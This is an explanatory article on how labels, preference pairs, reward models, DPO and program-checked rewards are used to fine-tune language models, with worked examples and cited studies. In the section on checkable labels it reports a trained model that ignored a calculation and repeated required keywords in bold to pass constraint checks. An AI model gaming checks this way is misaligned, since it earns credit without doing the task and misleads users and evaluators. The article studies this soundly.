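# Labelled training data for language models: human and automated annotation for instruction following and harm reduction

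## What is a training label, and where does it enter training?

A training label, or annotation, is information that accompanies a piece of training data and that the training process uses. A label on a piece of text can be as short as a yes or no or as long as a complete written answer. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation* (Tan, Beigi and colleagues, 2024) lists class labels, confidence scores and preference labels among the kinds in use, along with linguistic labels such as the roles of words in a sentence. The annotator, which assigns the label, may be a person, a hand-written rule, a small specialised model or another language model. Developers use labels to decide which text to train a model to imitate, which to train it to avoid and which to leave out of training.

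### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model works through a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the aim as a sum:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \Pr_{\theta}(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

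Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of texts, $x$ is one text, and $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ of its $m$ tokens, with $x_0$ a start symbol. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and $\Pr_{\theta}$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token given the earlier ones. "Arg max" means choosing the parameters that make the total as large as possible. Nobody has to label the texts, because the next token serves as the right answer.

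The sum has no term for the quality of a text, so a token from a forum post with dangerous advice counts as much as a token from a medical textbook. A model therefore learns to imitate the falsehoods, offensive comments, private details and buggy code that Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) list in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* as examples of undesirable internet text. Some of this is still useful for a model to know about. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to be aware of the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

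Pretraining data also includes unhelpful text. On a web page, a question may well be followed by another question, so a pretrained model that receives a question may continue with more of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI's InstructGPT project started from this mismatch.

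Fine-tuning continues training the model on a much smaller, selected dataset. Xiao and Zhu put the usual size at tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, or fewer if they are very good. This is hardly enough data to teach a language or a science. Xiao and Zhu share the common explanation that the model acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining and the labelled examples activate it. Fine-tuning usually has two steps. The model first imitates good answers, then learns from judgements about answers that it or another model has produced.

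### One request and the labels it could carry

Suppose a user has dropped a thermometer on the kitchen floor and asks how to clean up the mercury. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *What to Do if a Mercury Thermometer Breaks* recommends getting people and pets out without letting anyone walk through the spill, opening the windows, and shutting the doors to the rest of the house. It then recommends putting on gloves, gathering the beads with a piece of cardboard, drawing them up with an eyedropper, sealing everything in bags, and asking the local health or fire department about disposal.

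The agency also warns against some methods a sensible person might try. A vacuum cleaner puts mercury into the air, a broom breaks it into smaller droplets, and mercury poured down the drain may lodge in the plumbing. An answer can therefore be fluent and polite but still dangerous. In this example, answer A follows the official steps and answer B recommends the vacuum cleaner.

| Label | What it could be here | Where it enters | How training uses it |
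|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Answer A, written out in full | First step of fine-tuning | Target to imitate |
| Preference | A is better than B | Second step of fine-tuning | Comparison |
| Harm category | Request: harmless; answer B: harmful advice | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Filter or tag |
| Topic | Household chemical safety | Mostly pretraining | Filter or weight |
| Quality score | A: 6 out of 7; B: 2 out of 7 | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Filter, weight or tag |

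A harm label must specify what it applies to. The request is harmless even though it concerns a poison, so a rule that flags the word "mercury" would mislabel it. Answer B should be flagged, but none of its words look dangerous. Pretraining data usually contains documents without requests, so the label applies to a whole document or to a sentence within it.

A single answer can also have several labels. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for a list of faults, including made-up facts, violent content and harmful advice. An earlier version of the form had a box for "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped it because it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text. They used the scores and yes-or-no marks to evaluate their models and trained on rankings of answers instead,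 so most of the marks were not training labels in the strict sense.

A filter, a weight and a tag are all small changes to the pretraining sum. Korbak and colleagues start from an annotator that gives each sentence or line of code a score $R$, higher for better text. Filtering and weighting then fit one pattern:

$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} w(x) \, \log \pi_{\theta}(x)$$

The term $\pi_{\theta}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $x$, and $w(x)$ is a multiplier that depends on the text's score. For a filter, $w$ is 1 if a document's average score is above some threshold and 0 if it isn't, so rejected documents contribute nothing. For a weight, $w$ is $\exp(R/\beta)$, applied to each sentence or line, where $R$ is the score and the constant $\beta$ sets how much it counts. For example, suppose a toxicity score runs from 0 (harmless) down to −1 (certainly toxic). With $\beta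 = 1$, the most toxic sentence still counts for about 37% as much as a harmless one. With $\beta = 0.1$, it counts for less than 0.01% as much, so the weight in effect acts as a filter.

Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of the text, so that a developer can later ask the model for the good kind. The tag doesn't change the multiplier.

No topic is bad in itself, so developers use topic labels to set the proportions of law, code, chemistry or casual chat in the training data. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) treats these proportions as one of the choices that a pretrained model's performance depends on.

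### Annotators, guidelines and classifiers

A labelling guideline defines what a label means. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Changing the guideline can change the label even when the answers stay the same. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They could easily rank the same two answers to a harmful request in opposite orders under these different priorities.

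Rules are the simplest automated annotators. Korbak and colleagues used pattern matching to find phone numbers and credit card numbers, and an existing style checker to count faults in Python code. A rule applies the same test every time, but it misses cases its writer didn't anticipate.

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that assigns a category or a score to a text. Developers typically train it on examples that people have labelled, then run it over far more text than people could read. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on labelled online comments. It outputs a probability, which becomes a yes-or-no label only when somebody sets a threshold.

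Two figures describe how well a classifier does. Precision is the share of the items it flagged that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of the deserving items that it flagged:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all items that deserve a flag}}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 web pages about household chemicals give dangerous advice, and a classifier flags 160 pages, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 80%. A filter built on it would remove 80 good pages and let 20 bad ones through. The good pages removed could quite possibly include the EPA's own, because it mentions mercury, vacuum cleaners and drains. A stricter threshold flags fewer pages, which usually raises precision and never raises recall. Calculating either figure requires someone to have decided which pages should be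 flagged. Where people disagree about that, the agreement between annotators has to be measured first.

### From labels to losses

During fine-tuning, a label does its work through a loss, a number that training tries to make small. The loss for demonstrations is the simplest. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write it in the now standard form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\theta}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}} \left[ \log \pi_{\theta}(y \mid x) \right]$$

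SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the first of the two steps. Here $x$ is now the prompt, $y$ is the answer to imitate, and $\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole answer when it receives the prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$, and the minus sign makes the loss smaller when the answer is more probable. The loss is the same sum as in pretraining, except that, as Xiao and Zhu explain, only the answer's tokens count towards it, so the model is trained to write the advice on mercury but not the question.

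A demonstration of answer A contains no information about answer B. If the model already gives B some probability, training on A lowers it only indirectly. A comparison labels B as worse than A, so training can lower B's probability directly. Rafailov and colleagues also note that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one.

To learn from comparisons, developers need a link between "A is better than B" and a number. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer depends on the two rewards:

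$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. The symbol $r_A$ stands for $r(x, A)$, the reward for answering the prompt $x$ with A, and $r_B$ is the same for B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the label records which answer the annotator preferred but not whether either was good. Using this formula also means assuming that a single hidden reward underlies every annotator's choices, which is a strong assumption if the annotators want different things.

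A reward model is a model that learns to supply $r$. Its loss is small when the answer that the annotator preferred, $y_w$ (for "winner"), gets a higher reward than the loser, $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) \right]$$

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for diverging from its starting version.

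Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model. For any given reward, the language model that best balances reward against the drift penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In this setting $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

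$$r(x, y) = \beta \big[ \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

where $\pi$ is that best model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, kept frozen as a reference, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and very expensive to estimate. It depends on the prompt alone, though, so it is the same for both answers and drops out when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

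$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma( \beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l ) \big]$$

The average runs over the preference pairs. For the winning answer, $\rho_w$ is the probability that the model in training gives to it, $\pi_{\theta}(y_w \mid x)$, divided by the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it; $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the losing answer. The two models are identical at the start of training, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the winning answer and halves that of the losing answer, with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. If an annotator chose the worse answer by mistake, the update favours that answer. The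 loss depends only on the ratio of $\rho_w$ to $\rho_l$, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable, provided the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Labelling text and generating it

Labelling a web page with its topic doesn't change the page, but writing answer A creates new text. Wu makes roughly the same distinction. Selecting, reweighting or reordering existing data counts as optimising it, and producing data from nothing does not, although Wu does include model-written text that extends an existing dataset. Self-training, an older technique, is clearly a form of labelling because the machine produces only the labels. As Xiao and Zhu describe it, a few labelled examples train a first classifier, which assigns provisional labels to unlabelled text, and those labels train its successor.

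Demonstrations blur the line between a label and the text being labelled, since the answer is both a label on the prompt and a new text. The line is even harder to draw when language models are the annotators. Tan and colleagues distinguish the annotator from the learner, the model that trains on the labels, and describe a preference label as a score between 0 and 1 that the annotator gives to a pair of candidate answers. But another model may have written the candidates too. In the pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues, one model writes the user's side of a conversation and two possible replies. A second model judges the pair 32 times, with the order shuffled, and the majority decides. The winning reply is then used as a demonstration in the first step of fine-tuning and as the better half of a preference pair in the second.

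A single family of models can write responses, label them and learn from the results. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document about the values and behaviour it wants from them. Claude uses the constitution, in effect as a labelling guideline, to write responses and to rank possible responses. The responses and rankings can then be used to train later versions of Claude.

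The distinction is still useful when something goes wrong. A label on an existing page can be checked against the page itself, which somebody wrote for other reasons. With generated data, the mistake may be in the answer, the label or both. If one model generates advice to sweep up the mercury with a broom, and the model that judges it has learned the same bad advice, the pair gets a confident label, and there may be nothing else in the dataset to contradict it.

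## How do labelled examples teach a model to follow instructions?

OpenAI trained its 2022 InstructGPT models with demonstrations, then preference labels, then reinforcement learning, an order that many later developers have kept. The starting point was GPT-3, a pretrained model with up to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was capable but often failed to carry out requests. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French to write a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it produced three more story-writing instructions. InstructGPT wrote the story, although very little of its labelled data was in French.

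### The InstructGPT pipeline

The contractors who made the labels came through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote their own replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Of the nineteen contractors who later answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

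OpenAI first needed prompts so that it could collect demonstrations. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3 because it handled them badly, so contractors wrote the first ones. OpenAI trained an early model on their work and let customers try it on a test page, which brought in real requests. The final training set had 11,295 prompts from contractors and 1,430 from customers. Contractors wrote fewer instructions than their total suggests, since the researchers built several data points from a single instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. The answers were also short, and half of those to contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

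For the second step, the contractors ranked answers to 33,207 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. These rankings give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs for training the reward model. The third step, reinforcement learning, used another 31,144 customer prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

During training, the contractors put helpfulness first. OpenAI's guidance for the final evaluations describes a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question they meant to ask. For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Such guidance can have unintended effects on the model. OpenAI had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged on easy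 questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Training on demonstrations alone produced part of the gain, and training on comparisons added more. Contractors who had produced none of the training labels had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

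The evaluation measured which answers people preferred on the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, so it doesn't show that the small model knew more than the large one. OpenAI also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the one trained only on the contractors' roughly 13,000 demonstrations. The kinds of requests in the evaluation help explain this result. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

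### How many demonstrations are enough?

If 13,000 suitable examples can beat a million unsuitable ones, even fewer might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from web forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They deliberately varied the prompts but kept the answers uniform. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length that were not written in the first person.

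Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same LLaMA model that the team had trained on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 model-written examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with users. They tested the idea further with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, asking ChatGPT to grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades, but filtering the examples for quality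 raised the average by about half a point. Adding 30 conversations with several turns, a format missing from the original 1,000 examples, raised the share of LIMA's conversational replies that the team judged excellent from 45% to 76%.

Meta's developers made a similar choice with Llama 2 later in 2023, using fewer, better demonstrations instead of a larger and more uneven collection. But Zhou and colleagues admit that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a poor answer from LIMA, and that the mental effort of writing examples like LIMA's is hard to scale up. With only 13 training examples of refusing or partly refusing a request, the model also missed some implied bad intentions. When asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep the dog quiet, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

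Whether 1,000 examples are enough depends heavily on what researchers measure. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems with worked solutions. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the maths copy got 46.5% right and the LIMA copy 14.7%. They also used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. For the same problems, it chose the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. This casts some doubt on LIMA's finding that more data doesn't help, because that finding also relied on a language model's grades.

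When Raghavendra and colleagues trained on steadily larger sets, accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is a constant that differs between models and tasks. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law must eventually break down, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it fitted maths and coding more closely than instruction following. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with 1,000 examples and more.

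So the strong reading of the hypothesis, that a handful of examples brings a model to its best performance, looks wrong for reasoning tasks. It is less clear that the extra examples taught the model to reason. They could instead have made an ability from pretraining easier to reach. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute has dragged on because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information one must add to a model before it performs a task to a given standard:

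$$C(T_{\delta} \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{ \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_{T}(P_{\theta}) \geq \delta \}$$

The left side is the complexity of task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$. It equals the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score using the model. The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra parameters, so all three ways of adapting a model can be compared by program length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many otherwise complex tasks achievable with a short program.

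For some tasks, the programs that adapt a model are very short. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Following instructions took longer programs. On IFEval, which tests 25 kinds of instruction that software can check, the models scored best with programs of a little over a megabyte, which is still tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

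These figures can't be converted into numbers of labels, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the data used to find it, and a short program may take a lot of labelled data to discover. They also find that ordinary fine-tuning has a substantial effect. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. In the fully fine-tuned version, going beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference, though its developers had included training data for this kind of test. Overall, the evidence favours a modest version of LIMA's claim. Pretraining supplies most of what the model needs, and a few hundred good examples can set how it answers, but it needs many more to use its abilities reliably on hard tasks.

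### Demonstrations written by models

A model can generate more examples so that people don't have to write them. Yizhong Wang and his co-authors proposed this in 2022 under the name Self-Instruct. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025) describes it as a method in which a language model generates its own instruction data and then trains on it. People write a small set of seed tasks, and GPT-3 receives some of them as examples and generates new ones. GPT-3 then trains on the resulting instructions and answers as demonstrations.

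Training a model on examples it wrote itself makes sense if fine-tuning mostly draws out existing abilities, since those examples can hardly teach it new facts. Before such training, GPT-3 could already write a request followed by an answer when its prompt included a few examples. Training on thousands of these pairs makes answering its normal behaviour, so it no longer needs examples in the prompt.

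*ALMA* (2024) describes a later and much larger version. The researchers drew three to five prompts at random from 5,000 seeds, showed them to a pretrained model and had it write another. Repeating this and removing duplicates gave them 100 million different prompts. Most of these resembled common requests, so random sampling would have picked few of the unusual and difficult ones. To avoid this, the researchers sorted the prompts into a million clusters by similarity. For each round of training, they selected a number of clusters, such as 50,000, and took one unused prompt from each.

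Variety doesn't guarantee correct answers. Alpaca's 52,000 examples were generated automatically in this way, and a model trained on them did worse than the same base model trained on LIMA's 1,000. However, that comparison dates from early 2023, and the models that write demonstrations have improved a great deal since.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Most companies don't publish their fine-tuning data, so open projects give the best view of current practice. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released a fine-tuning recipe called Tülu 3, which it soon applied to its own OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages. The first trains on demonstrations, combining the best existing instruction datasets with a large amount of synthetic data (data in which a model wrote the text, the labels or both). To vary the synthetic prompts, the researchers had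 a model write them from the viewpoints of many imaginary people. This stage used 939,104 prompts for the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The second stage is DPO on preference pairs, some of which include answers from the model being trained. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage:

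| Test | Demonstrations | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar checkable instructions) | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, graded by an LLM judge) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |

Preference pairs made the largest difference after the demonstrations, especially in chat. Reinforcement learning added a few points in maths and in following unfamiliar instructions. The knowledge score changed by less than three points throughout, which fits the view that fine-tuning changes how a model uses its knowledge more than how much it has.

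Olmo 3, released in late 2025, keeps the three stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes how the base model was pretrained, and covers an experimental version that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The institute publishes a separate dataset for each stage, so outsiders can repeat the training. *WildTrace* (2026), for instance, retrained all three stages to study whether one can detect which examples a model was trained on.

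The published data partly shows who writes demonstrations now. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of Olmo 3's data breakdown, which lists 2.1 million demonstrations in the first stage and 150,000 preference pairs in the second. OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, provides 7,132 of the demonstrations, or about 0.3%. Another 302,406, about 14%, come from WildChat, a log of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so people wrote the prompts and a model wrote the answers. Three sets of synthetic maths problems from Tülu 3 make up about 10%. There is no single figure for the human share because sources like WildChat mix human and model writing. For InstructGPT, the contractors had written the demonstrations themselves.

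In the same breakdown, datasets made to teach models to follow precise instructions, such as limits on length or format, supply about 7% of the demonstrations but 28% of the preference pairs.

### Labels that a program can check

Suppose the user with the broken thermometer asks for cleaning advice in exactly three bullet points. A few lines of code can count the bullets and return 1 if there are three and 0 otherwise. This number is a label, and assigning it to a new answer takes almost no computation. Developers can use it to select demonstrations, to build preference pairs, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, in place of a reward model's score.

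Pyatkin and colleagues train with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in their main experiments, and the program scores them all. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 answers have three bullet points, those 4 each get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other 12 each get about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When a prompt contains several constraints, the reward is a weighted sum of the separate checks, so an answer that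 meets only some of the constraints gets partial credit.

Developers had been training on the constraint types in IFEval, and by 2025 even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models had learned the general skill. It has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models earlier that year, scored below 50%. The team also wrote 29 constraints for training and kept them separate from the test.

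The skill carried over in part. Training the DPO version of Tülu 3 on the IFEval constraints and the 29 new ones raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The IFBench gains varied by category, with scores rising from 7% to 48% on word-choice constraints but only from 45% to 53% on counting. Training prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than prompts with fewer, even though the test prompts contained at most three. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than models whose training had covered the lower range.

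Demonstrations were not essential for this skill. A pretrained Qwen2.5 model that went straight to reinforcement learning, with a prompt format that encouraged it to reason first, scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench. But it scored very low on chat and maths because it had no training in either.

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning made better use of the labels than DPO. They used the same prompts and checking programs for both methods. For DPO, they paired an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. When both methods started from Tülu 3's DPO version, reinforcement learning scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7. On IFBench, which tests constraints the model hadn't trained on, the scores were 30.6 and 29.3. That difference is about four prompts out of 300, which gives little reason to prefer either method for unfamiliar constraints.

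The main weakness of these labels is that they cover only what the program checks. An answer that recommended vacuuming up the mercury would still earn full marks if it had three bullet points. In one of the study's examples, the prompt asks for a flower shop's profit and requires certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The trained model ignored the calculation and kept repeating the keywords in bold. Its score on the AlpacaEval 2 chat questions fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

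To remedy this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model. An answer that passes a check gains an extra point if the reward model also scores it above a threshold, and loses half a point if it doesn't. This brought the chat score back up to 31.6, with IFEval at 86.1. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, but the IFBench score was 30, well below the 44.6 of the version trained on program checks alone and not far above the 25.5 before training. Other training settings differed between the runs, so the reward model may not be responsible for the whole drop. Still, the version trained on checks alone may have made much of its apparent progress on unfamiliar constraints by neglecting the rest of the request.

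A simple program can't check many ordinary instructions, such as "keep the tone friendly". *VerIF* (2025) combines code with a language model that judges whether an answer meets the constraints. Its training data covers five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style), and the trained model also improved on most of the IFEval types missing from that data. With both kinds of check, the model scored 84.5 on IFEval and 72 on CFBench, another test of instruction following. Without the language model, the scores fell to 74.7 and 59. Without the code, the IFEval score fell to 76.2, while the CFBench score stayed about the same, at 73.

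## How are labels used to choose data for one task or domain?

Open fine-tuning datasets contain millions of demonstrations on many subjects. Labels can help a developer pick out the ones needed for a particular purpose, such as building a medical assistant. A label might give the subject of the request, the quality of the answer, or how close the example is to the target task. Alternatively, the developer can keep all the data and put the labels in the prompts, so that users can later choose the kind of answer they want.

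### Tags for topics and skills

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT tag the requests in public fine-tuning datasets without giving it a fixed list of tags. A coding request could get separate tags for the task, the output format and the error handling. ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 different tags, many of them variants such as "information retrieval" and "information_retrieval". The team dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, then merged spelling variants and near-synonyms, which left 6,587. They also merged tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". They had GPT-4 check 2,000 tagged requests, and it marked every tag correct in 96.1% of them.

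To choose training data, Lu and colleagues sorted a pool of 306,044 examples by number of tags, from most to fewest. They went down the list and took an example only if it had a tag not yet covered in that pass. At the end of each pass they cleared the record of covered tags and started again, until they had 6,000 examples. These averaged 16.6 tags each, compared with 4.5 in the pool.

A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the 6,000 examples scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 125,000 examples, scored 6.39. GPT-4's repeated grades for the first model had a standard deviation of 0.04, so the two models effectively tied, although the first used about a twentieth as much data.

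Lu and colleagues wanted a good general chat model. For a single domain, a developer would first keep only the requests with relevant tags, then use the same procedure to select a varied subset. But the tags describe only the request, so a medical question has the same tags whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Quality scores from a language model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5. They kept examples that scored at least 4.5, which cut the dataset from 52,002 examples to 9,229. Three people used 160 prompts to compare a 13-billion-parameter model trained on this subset with one trained on the full dataset. By majority vote, the subset model won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64. On four standard benchmarks, it also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples, though sometimes by less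 than a point.

A quality threshold can still leave many near-duplicates. DEITA, the method in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), therefore considers complexity and diversity as well as quality. A specially trained scorer rates the whole pool, and DEITA then adds examples one at a time, skipping any that closely match those already chosen. The paper reports that the resulting models matched or outperformed open models trained on ten times as much data.

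Researchers don't agree on what "quality" means here. Wu notes that some count diversity as part of it and others measure diversity separately. Quality scores also depend on the judge, and LLM judges have their own biases.

### Closeness to a few target examples

Neither a tag nor a quality score measures whether an example will help with a particular task. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, estimate this from gradients. The gradient of an example's loss gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that loss fastest, and a basic training step moves the parameters the opposite way. For a small step, the effect on a target example is roughly

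$$\ell(z'; \theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z'; \theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z'; \theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the target example, $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, barely changes it if they are at right angles, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

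Short answers tend to score higher on the plain product of the gradients, because a long answer's gradient is an average over many tokens and tends to be smaller. Xia and colleagues therefore use the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ignores their size. They also replace the training example's gradient with the step that Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, would take.

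The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, saving a copy after each of four passes. This uses LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed.
2. Compute a gradient for every example in the pool at each saved copy, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Do the same for the target examples, averaging the gradients within each subtask. Each pool example's score is the sum of its cosines across the saved copies, weighted by the step size. If there are several subtasks, the highest score counts.
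4. Train the final model on the top 5% of the pool.

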